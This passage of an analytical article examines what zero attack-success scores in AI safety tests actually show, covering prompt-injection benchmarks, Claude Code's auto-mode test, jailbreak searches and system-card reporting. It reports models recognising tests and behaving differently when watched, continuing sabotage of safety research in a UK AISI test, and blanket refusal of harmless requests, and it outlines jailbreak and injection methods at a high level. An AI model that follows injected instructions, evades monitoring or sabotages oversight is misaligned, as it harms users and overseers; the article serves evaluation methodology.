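Weidener and colleagues attribute much of the difference in RefusalBench to the route they used to access each model. After adjusting for task and risk level, they found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval, adjusted for the small number of models, is 5.7 to 78. They found no significant difference between American and Asian providers (p = 0.39), but with so few models the test could easily have missed one.

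The most direct evidence for a filter is that every Claude refusal on the should-refuse controls was marked as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues also point out that 99.8% of Claude's refusals in the main test were recorded with the reason "safety policy", but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the benchmark automatically gives filtered replies that label.

They then tried four other sets of standing instructions with five of the models, on 36 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate varied by only 5.6 percentage points, while Amazon Nova Pro's rose from zero to 86.7% when the instructions told it to refuse if in doubt. The Claude models' rates may have been stable because a filter ignored the instructions or, in Opus 4.7's case, because it already refused nearly all these prompts and its rate had little room to rise.

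Nobody ran the same Claude model with and without its filter, which would have shown how much the model itself refuses. The results therefore describe Anthropic's service, including the filter, rather than the models alone.

### Lacking the skill to comply

A prompt injection succeeds only if the agent follows the instruction and then manages to carry it out:

success rate = share of injections followed × share of those carried out

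Like low judge sensitivity, a low completion rate weakens the upper bound. If an agent can complete only a tenth of the injected tasks it begins, zero successes in 300 attempts mean that it may still try to follow up to 10% of injections. If it can complete none, the test gives no upper bound.

*AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test of prompt injection against agents, found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection got them to attempt it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports an attack success rate of exactly zero on AgentDojo's easiest tasks for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training. That version completed only 28% of the users' tasks under attack. Inability cannot explain the whole result, because the original model completed even fewer user tasks (25%) and attacks on it succeeded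 4.2% of the time. The extra training probably did make the model more resistant, but its limited skill makes it hard to tell by how much.

The format in which an agent reads a web page can have the same effect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used 5,200 runs to test injections found on web pages. Attacks succeeded less often when models had to read raw page code, often because the model failed before producing usable output. Converting the pages to plain text made the injections much more likely to work. A low attack success rate on raw code could therefore rise once the agent has a better page reader.

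*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* gives the clearest example of a model scoring zero because it was unable to comply. Mistral-7B refused all 100 harmful and all 100 harmless requests written in mathematical bold letters because it could not read them.

Among 2026 models, the more capable ones are no longer reliably more vulnerable. *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, reports attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5 is more vulnerable than GPT-5-Nano, as the old pattern would predict, but GPT-5.4 is less vulnerable than GPT-5 despite being newer. Dziemian and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's family and training affect its vulnerability more than its raw capability does.

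Highly capable models can now score zero as well. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that attacks with fixed goals never succeeded against three recent models on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark. The researchers then chose goals that were close to the user's task but would make its result incorrect.

| Model | Fixed goals, 1 or 3 attempts | Goals near the user's task, 1 attempt | Goals near the user's task, 3 attempts |
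|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 14.7% | 35.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% | 16.0% | 41.0% |

These agents can carry out injected instructions, so a general lack of skill does not explain their zero scores. Part of the increase comes from the milder goals, since an incorrect result is often less serious than a harmful one. On AgentDojo, harmful goals near the user's task succeeded in 1.4% to 5.7% of single attempts, compared with 0.0% to 2.2% for fixed goals.

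### Recognising the test

Some models write in their reasoning that someone may be testing them. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran 55 harmful FORTRESS prompts 500 times each on Qwen3-32B. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

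This comparison exaggerates the effect of recognizing a test, because a blatantly harmful prompt may cause both the suspicion and the refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences about a test into reasoning that had not mentioned one. The refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher with a sentence about testing the model's ability to refuse than with one about following complex instructions. They chose the 55 prompts because these made the model suspicious unusually often, so the average effect on ordinary test prompts is probably smaller.

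Even when Qwen recognised a safety test, it failed to refuse about one time in five, so recognition alone would not have given it a zero. But recognition could be enough to bring a more robust model's score down to zero. Suppose attacks on such a model succeed 2% of the time in ordinary use, and a third as often when it recognises a test. Recognition then raises the chance of no successes in 100 independent attempts from 13% to 51%.

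Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that when open-weight models said they recognized a test, this had little causal effect on their answers. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

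UK AISI did find a zero in a related kind of test, where none of the models it examined sabotaged safety research unprompted. When testers placed the models partway through an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute is concerned that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, but the two tests differ in too many ways to show that recognition caused the zero in the first. None of these studies traces a zero attack success rate to test recognition.

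Test recognition can still distort comparisons, because some models detect tests more often than others. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 recognised a test and adjusted its behaviour in 60% of cases, compared with 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the tester expects the attack to succeed. If the attack fails there too, something is wrong with the attack, the software or the judge. The tester can check every step by running the full attack on a permissive model, or check only the judge by giving it planted harmful replies.

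*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena in which one program attacks a chatbot and another defends it. The researchers planted invented secrets, such as account numbers, so that the judge could tell whether the chatbot had leaked a planted secret or made one up. The same attacker played 30 rounds against each combination of defence and chatbot, and one of the defences was deliberately minimal.

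With the weakest defence, the attacker won 21 of 30 rounds against a chatbot running the small model Ministral 3B and none of 30 against one running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 21 wins show that the attacker could succeed and that the judge could register it, so a broken test is unlikely to explain the zero, though the attacks may not have suited Gemini. The platform also did not record which model ran each chatbot. Shen and colleagues worked this out later from request logs, and the match for Gemini is based on a single run.

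Even with a positive control, a single run can be unreliable. Three runs of the weakest defence with GPT-4o gave success rates of 0.2, 0.0 and 0.2, an average of 13%. If each round had an independent 13% chance of success, a run of 30 rounds would have no successes only 1.4% of the time. The rounds within a run were therefore probably related, which is plausible because the attacker received hints based on earlier rounds. If so, the usual upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate after 0 successes in 30 rounds would be too low.

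ACEA also shows why testers need to know what stopped an attack. In one run, a minimal defence had a perfect record over 30 rounds without blocking anything, because the chatbot itself refused every attack.

### Three controls to run alongside the attacks

The first control is to run the same attacks on an undefended model, with the same software and judge. If an attack is expected to work half the time, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. Telling a robust model to be lenient may not make it vulnerable enough to serve as this control. When Shen and colleagues gave the GPT-4o chatbot its most permissive instructions, the success rate was 0.10, no higher than before. Testers should also run the model without any attack, in case it sometimes does what the attacker wants anyway. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured that rate on documents without injections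 and subtracted it.

The second control is a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, in the same template or encoding as the attack. Harmless requests without that template or encoding would have missed most of Llama's blanket refusals. The choice of harmless requests also matters, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a model can look well balanced on one set and refuse heavily on another. Evaluators should report refusal rates on the harmless requests separately, because a composite score such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index can hide them.

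The third control checks whether the model can do the task when it has permission. For an agent, the user can openly ask for the same action in a sandbox. For dangerous knowledge, testers can use a harmless task of similar difficulty or a version of the model without refusal training.

The table gives invented results for four tests in which the target scored 0 of 100.

| Attacks that worked on the undefended model | Harmless twins answered | Permitted tasks completed | Likely reading of the zero |
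|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 48 of 50 | 19 of 20 | The target, or a filter around it, stops these attacks selectively |
| 12 of 20 | 4 of 50 | 19 of 20 | The target refuses nearly everything in this form |
| 12 of 20 | 47 of 50 | 0 of 20 | The target cannot do the task |
| 0 of 20 | 48 of 50 | 19 of 20 | The attack or the scoring may not work at all |

These controls do not reveal whether the model recognizes a test, because it may behave differently in all of them than it would in real use. Testers can make the requests look more like real use and see whether attacks succeed more often. Checking that the model no longer mentions a test is not enough. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code differently when a task looked like a test. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's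 reasoning, a difference of seven percentage points in its coding behavior remained.

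## What did the zero reported for Claude Code in August 2026 show?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a comparison to which nearly all of these explanations could apply. In auto mode, an automatic check replaces the user's approval of the coding agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test the mode with prompt injections and to run the same attacks on OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar mode called Auto-review.

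Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have done the user irreversible harm in real life, for example by leaking private data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs also ran both products in a mode without the automatic check. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Target | Automatic check | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
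| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | On | 0% for each | 0 of 720 for each |
| The same three models | Off | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | On | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Off | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The second row assumes that the average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts on each.

### The conditions

Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, but it did not have access to the scenarios, so it could not train its models on them or adjust auto mode to them.

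Both products used the same browser tools, built by Trajectory Labs. This removed one difference between them but also left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks than on tasks where tools returned text, so the 5.83% might have been lower with OpenAI's extension.

The results are for Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the versions available on 17 July. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before the article appeared, and Anthropic notes that this release could change the results.

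The models also ran at different effort settings, which control how much they reason. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at "max" and the Claude models at "high". Anthropic chose "max" to show GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning as much as it can, but more reasoning does not always make a model more resistant to attacks, so the difference could have favoured either company. In the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that extended thinking lowered the attack success rate against the older Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browser use.

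### How low is the bound?

For each Claude model, the upper bound on the true success rate is 0.42% if all 720 attempts were independent. If the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, there are only 72 independent observations and the bound is 4.1%.

Adding the three models' results together would give 0 of 2,160 and an upper bound of 0.14%. That bound would be misleading because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios and came from the same developer.

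The 129-scenario browser test in the Opus 5 system card, which made ten attempts at each scenario, can provide a rough figure for the correlation between runs. The table shows the results with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successes per broken scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
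| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 5.0 |

Fitting a beta-binomial model to the Opus 5 row gives a correlation of about 0.6, which puts the bound for 0 of 720 at about 1.7%. The Sonnet 5 row implies a correlation below 0.1 and a bound of about 0.5%. Both correlations come from different attacks in a different product, so of these bounds, only 4.1% holds whatever the correlation is.

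### How strong is the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol?

Each scenario can contribute up to ten successes, so the 42 successes could come from as few as five scenarios. A result of 42 against none would be overwhelming evidence of a difference if every attempt were independent, but attempts at the same scenario may not be. The table therefore uses Fisher's exact test to compare possible numbers of scenarios with at least one success against 0 of 72.

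| Scenarios broken on GPT-5.6 Sol | Average successes in each | p-value against 0 of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.001 |

Anthropic did not publish the number of broken scenarios, so the totals alone do not show how strong the contrast is. The browser test suggests that more than five scenarios were broken. In the four rows above, broken scenarios averaged between 1.3 and 5.4 successes each. If GPT-5.6 Sol's successes were spread similarly, they came from at least eight scenarios, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

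The results with the automatic checks off give firmer evidence. The 137 successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol must have come from at least 14 scenarios, while successful attacks on any one Claude model can have come from at most about two. Even in this least favourable case, the difference is significant (p = 0.002), and auto mode cannot explain it because it was off.

Another test supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some.

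### How much did auto mode add?

Only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded when auto mode was off, so it had almost nothing to stop (a floor effect). The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). If auto mode had no effect and the attempts were independent, a test of this size would produce no successes about 14% of the time.

The test provides more evidence about OpenAI's check than about Anthropic's. OpenAI's check, Auto-review, cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, a drop of 69%.

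Anthropic's own browser test, which used another of its products, Claude Cowork, provides better evidence for auto mode. Against Opus 4.8, about 400 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without safeguards, compared with one when auto mode was on. For Mythos 5, successful attempts fell from about 380 to zero. Because so many attacks succeeded without safeguards, the test could show whether auto mode made a difference.

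Auto mode missed some attacks in other tests described in the August article. In one study, it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and let the other 11% through. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were designed to find failures, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Still, a check with miss rates like these is unlikely to stop every attack on its own. The zero in Trajectory Labs' test is probably due more to the models than to auto mode, because the models hardly ever followed the injected instructions.

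### Attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7

Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not among those reported. All the published rates are therefore for transfer attacks, and the choice of source model could have affected the comparison in either direction.

Developing the attacks on Opus 4.7 may have put the Claude models at a disadvantage, since they are probably more similar to it than GPT-5.6 Sol is. If so, the gap would have been even larger with attacks developed on an unrelated model.

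But Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to study the weaknesses of Opus 4.7 and train them out of later models, which it could have done without seeing any of the 72 scenarios. The attacks might then have relied on the weaknesses that Anthropic had already fixed, while an attacker who started from the newer models would have found others.

Anthropic has not removed all the weaknesses its models share. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that browser attacks first developed on Opus 4.7 still succeed against newer Claude models when those models run without additional safeguards. The card also has results for a Gray Swan attack program that trained on earlier Claude models and then attacked newer ones in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows the results for models with extended thinking on and no safeguards against prompt injection.

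| Model | Trajectory Labs, check off | Gray Swan, successful attempts | Gray Swan, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average for all three | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% on average for all three | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.09% on average for all three | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

So the three models that tied at zero in August differed widely in a harder test. Gray Swan's program had an advantage in that test because it trained on the test scenarios themselves. Some attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 5 may have gone to Opus 4.8 instead, because Anthropic's filters can divert requests to that model.

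New attacks can also raise the measured rate for a model that has already been tested. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, when the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks. In the coding test, the rate per attempt rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. The September tests were the first to include requests diverted to Opus 4.8, which may explain part of either increase.

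These results don't show how often an attacker would succeed by developing attacks directly against Claude Code in auto mode or against GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attacker could probably succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol more often than the reported 5.83%.

### Could something else have produced the zero?

A broken test is unlikely to explain the zero. The scoring recorded 179 successes in Codex and about two in Claude Code with auto mode off, so it could detect a success in both products. Anthropic did not describe how Trajectory Labs judged the attempts or how often the judge made mistakes. A leaked file or a fraudulent payment is easier to verify than harmful text, but if the judge detected only 80% of real successes, the 4.1% bound would rise to 5.1%.

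Some attacks may never have reached the model, for example because the agent did not open the page containing the injection. Anthropic selected the scenarios for its own browser test so that the model always saw the attack, but it does not report whether Trajectory Labs did the same. Only 14 of the 72 scenarios are known to contain an attack that worked on a reported model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If no others worked, the upper bound on a Claude model's attack success rate would be 19%. The number of working scenarios is probably much higher, since the attacks had been optimised on Opus 4.7. Publishing the success rate on Opus 4.7 would provide a positive control by showing how many scenarios worked.

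Opus 5 carried out injected instructions in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios, so lack of skill does not explain the result either. Blanket refusal is harder to rule out, because Anthropic did not report how many of the users' own tasks the agents completed during the attacks. In ordinary use, auto mode does not block everything. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block.

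The zero for Fable 5 may partly reflect another model's responses. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic's filters diverted 60% of runs on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Attack success rates were similar, at 1.13% for diverted runs and 1.43% for the rest. Anthropic did not report how many requests the filters diverted in Trajectory Labs' test.

Opus 5 may also have detected that these 72 scenarios were tests. Anthropic found that suspicions of being tested appeared less often in Opus 5's output than in that of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, but it did not publish how often they appeared in these scenarios.

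### Which claims did the zero support?

The result directly supports Anthropic's narrowest claim, that no attack in this evaluation succeeded against its models in auto mode. Together with the results without automatic checks and Gray Swan's benchmark, it also supports the claim that these Claude models resisted this kind of attack better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It does not give a reliable estimate of how much better, and it gives no basis for ranking the three Claude models.

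The article puts the comparison under a heading about auto mode reducing the risk of prompt injection. That may well be true, but the evidence for it comes from the browser test in Claude Cowork.

Some of Anthropic's staff made broader claims. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cat Wu telling a conference audience in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After the article appeared, her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that its title should have been "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A test of 72 scenarios with transferred attacks cannot support claims this broad, because even for similar scenarios, a result of zero is consistent with a success rate of up to 4.1%. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection,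 accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation that it stopped such attacks.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that targeted attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three of five, three of five and four of five trials, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. These trials are too few for a precise success rate, but they show that auto mode does not stop every attack. They do not contradict the zero, because the 72 scenarios tested classic prompt injection, and Willison (2026) points out in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that this was not one. Anthropic replied, according to Crosley, that auto mode was a best-effort convenience and not a security guarantee.

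Anthropic had already given a similar warning in the August article. It wrote that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

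## How do laboratories and benchmarks report that no attack worked?

Anthropic reported its Claude Code result as 0% for each model, but it also gave the number of scenarios and attempts, so readers can work out an upper bound on the true success rate. Many other reports give less information. Some use a different kind of figure, such as how long testers searched or how much an attacker would have to spend.

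The table shows five common ways to report that no attack worked. The confidence intervals come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the cost comes from the leaderboard that Timm and colleagues built at FAR.AI. The other examples come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Form of report | Example | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage alone | 0.0% success for prompt injections in tool-use scenarios, within 15 attempts | No upper bound |
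| Count with its denominator | No success in 110 browser scenarios | The same attacks would work in at most 2.7% of similar scenarios |
| Interval | 95% confidence intervals around refusal rates | The bound, without any calculation |
| Hours of searching | No universal jailbreak in about 74 hours | An average search takes at least 25 hours, if finds come at a constant rate |
| Minimum cost | No universal jailbreak below about $14,200 | A bound on the average cost, if the cost formula is right |

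### Percentages, counts and intervals

A reported rate of 0.0% can hide a few successful attacks because of rounding. On the Gray Swan benchmark behind the first example, five attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs across all kinds of scenario, a rate of 0.07%, which Anthropic rounds to 0.1%. Three successes in the same number of runs would have been rounded to 0.0%.

Perfect scores often lack a margin of error as well. Anthropic sent its models 300 plain requests that break its rules on elections. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them, with a margin of ±0.66%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100%, and Anthropic reported no margin for it, but the upper bound on its failure rate for similar requests is 1.0%.

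A count is more useful than a percentage, but readers also need to know which attempts the total includes. Gray Swan ran a stronger version of its automated attacker, Shade, on Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without safeguards against prompt injection, 56.87% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic's filters had diverted about 64% of the requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among those. No attack succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

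Both figures are correct. The zero is for Fable 5.1 on requests that the filters let through, while the 56.87% is for the combination of models that a customer would have faced with the same safeguards. If all 2,826 requests were independent, the upper bound for Fable 5.1 alone would be 0.11%. But the requests came from at most 40 scenarios, and if all runs of a scenario end the same way, the bound is at least 7.2%.

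OpenAI prints a 95% confidence interval next to the share of jailbreak prompts that GPT-6 Astra refused. OpenAI does not name the method used to calculate the interval in the accompanying text, and the choice of method would matter if the model had refused every prompt. For attacks that adapt over several turns, OpenAI reports how often the model withstood all of n attempts, for increasing values of n. Unlike a single percentage, these figures show how much repeated attempts help an attacker.

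OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. This avoids publishing more near-perfect scores, but readers can no longer compare new models with earlier ones on those tests.

### What the developers disclose about their tests

The number of attempts is only one of the things a reader needs. The table compares three tests, one from each organisation.

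| | Anthropic: browser attacks on Fable 5.1 | OpenAI: fixed jailbreak prompts on GPT-6 Astra | FAR.AI: universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Not in the accompanying text | 1,500 attacks, each on at least 40 requests per model |
| Source of the attacks | Developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacker models aimed at earlier GPT models | Mostly adapted from public techniques |
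| Judge | A program; no error rate | No error rate in the accompanying text | Misses 23.6% of successes and wrongly counts 2.3% of failures |
| Filters | Results with and without extra safeguards | Off | On |

In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode on, no attack worked on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one of 1,100 attempts worked on Fable 5. Anthropic traced that one success to a request that its filters had diverted to Opus 4.8.

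In OpenAI's test, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had played no part in creating Astra's training data. If Astra resists these prompts just as well as the others, it has probably learned to do more than recognise the attacks it trained on.

The filters can matter a great deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for Astra. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol when they tested it through OpenAI's API with the filters in place. The attacks and the definitions of success differed, so the two results do not measure the filters' effect, but they suggest that Sol's zero success rate is due in large part to the system around the model. OpenAI says it had improved that system's coverage of universal jailbreaks that its own automated attacks had found.

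Settings can also change without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan discovered that earlier system cards had labeled some runs "without thinking" although a change in the API's default had switched thinking on. Anthropic corrected the results in the September card.

Even when a card gives the necessary details, its summary can leave a different impression. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. An outside review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection. The reviewers accept that Anthropic disclosed such declines, but object that it did so quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

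Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution in its change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI wrote this about its alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, but it applies equally to jailbreak tests.

### How FAR.AI turned a failed search into a price

Timm and colleagues wanted a measure that would still say something about models they could not break. They started with 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role play and text encodings, which combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They could test only a small sample:

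1. A program put together 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red teamer designed another 500.
2. Each attack faced 8 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It advanced in a domain if it achieved at least 4 of the 8.
3. The remaining attacks faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to achieve at least half.
4. The survivors faced all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that achieved at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

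The red teamer's experience made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 designed attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 231 and 18. None of the attacks was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The price comes from the random attacks. If none of 1,000 is universal, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of such attacks that are. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 334 on average before finding one. Timm and colleagues combine this number with the cost of trying each attack:

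average cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × number of attacks tried

The cost also rises if the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because an attacker then has fewer distinct ideas to find. The number of attempts per attack depends on how sure the attacker wants to be of its success rate. Distinguishing a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with 80% power takes 103 attempts. With 334 attacks and 103 attempts at each, the published bound of $14,200 is about $0.41 per attempt.

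Timm and colleagues describe the result as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. But the formula gives an average cost, so a lucky attacker would pay less. If exactly 0.3% of attacks were universal, half of all attackers would find one within 231 tries, for about $9,800, and one in ten would find one within about 35 tries, for about $1,500.

The bound also seems to assume that an attacker makes 103 attempts with every attack. A more efficient attacker would first try each attack on 8 requests and drop it if it did badly. This screening cuts the estimated cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $3,300 to $393, but it leaves the bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. If nearly every attack failed the screening, the attacker would make about 8 attempts per attack, and at the same price per attempt the bound would fall to about $1,100.

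Every case without a universal jailbreak also has the same $14,200 bound. These cases are Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The formula is meant to use each model's own price per attempt, so identical bounds are surprising. The figure probably reflects the size of the search more than anything specific to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with other settings. When they changed the screening, the bound stayed between $12,500 and $14,200, and the models stayed in the same order. When they varied the number of confirming attempts from 21 to 441, costs changed roughly in proportion. The dollar figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. These recalculations all use the same attacks, so they cannot show whether other attacks would have worked.

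### What FAR.AI's judge and filters add to the zero

Timm and colleagues are unusually open about their judge, which counts a reply as a success only if it passes all three automated checks. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. People then re-examined every reply on which the red team and the judge had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. The judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes.

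These error rates make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. An attack that truly achieved 90% of the goals would have a measured success rate of about 69% and would not count as universal. To reach a measured 75%, an attack would have to achieve about 98% of the goals. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't rule out attacks that work on most requests in a domain.

In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, even an attack that achieved every goal would usually fall short of the threshold. The judge must miss fewer successes for some attacks, because Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

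They argue that judge errors do not affect the comparison between models, since the error rates were similar for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only models on which they could measure them. The labelled replies also included 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, but these contained no real successes that the judge could have missed. People had at first marked five of the GPT-5.5 replies as successes where the judge had counted failures, but the second review agreed with the judge on all five.

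The filters probably explain much of the result for Fable 5. Without a jailbreak, the API blocked 100% of the harmful requests to Fable 5 before the model could answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it blocked at least 80% of such requests in biology and cyber but less than 20% in the other domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show a similar pattern. Their filters blocked at least 80% of the biology requests without a jailbreak but at most 39% in any other domain, and biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for them.

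The search also left out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so leaving them out matters most for the two models that scored zero.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a floor and calls a zero "not a certificate of safety". A model that passes has resisted a particular set of common attacks, while one that fails has a weakness that other companies already know how to prevent.

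### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Other reports measure the search for attacks in hours. In an early example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

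The reported "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from usage logs and calibrated it with participants' own reports. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and the reported figure is based on the low end of that interval.

No participant got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required a similar level of detail to the unrestricted model, nobody got more than six answers. Participants did extract some harmful information, so the zero means only that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

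One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier had worked correctly. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a test of the whole system should count it, because an attacker would still have received the text.

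If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, and none are found in T hours, then we can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least about T/3 hours on average. For 4,720 hours, that is about 1,600 hours. This bound is rough because the rate is unlikely to be constant, since people learn as they go and some are far more skilled than others. The total also averages less than 12 hours per person invited, so it is weak evidence about an expert who works on the problem for months.

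The zero came from the prototype, which also refused far too many harmless requests for a finished product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an updated version of the system, and one participant passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The earlier zero was a fair description of the first test, but it did not predict how new attackers would do against a changed system.

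Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues credit both companies' strong results in 2026 to more than a year of work on such layers.

### "No universal jailbreak" and the jailbreaks of June 2026

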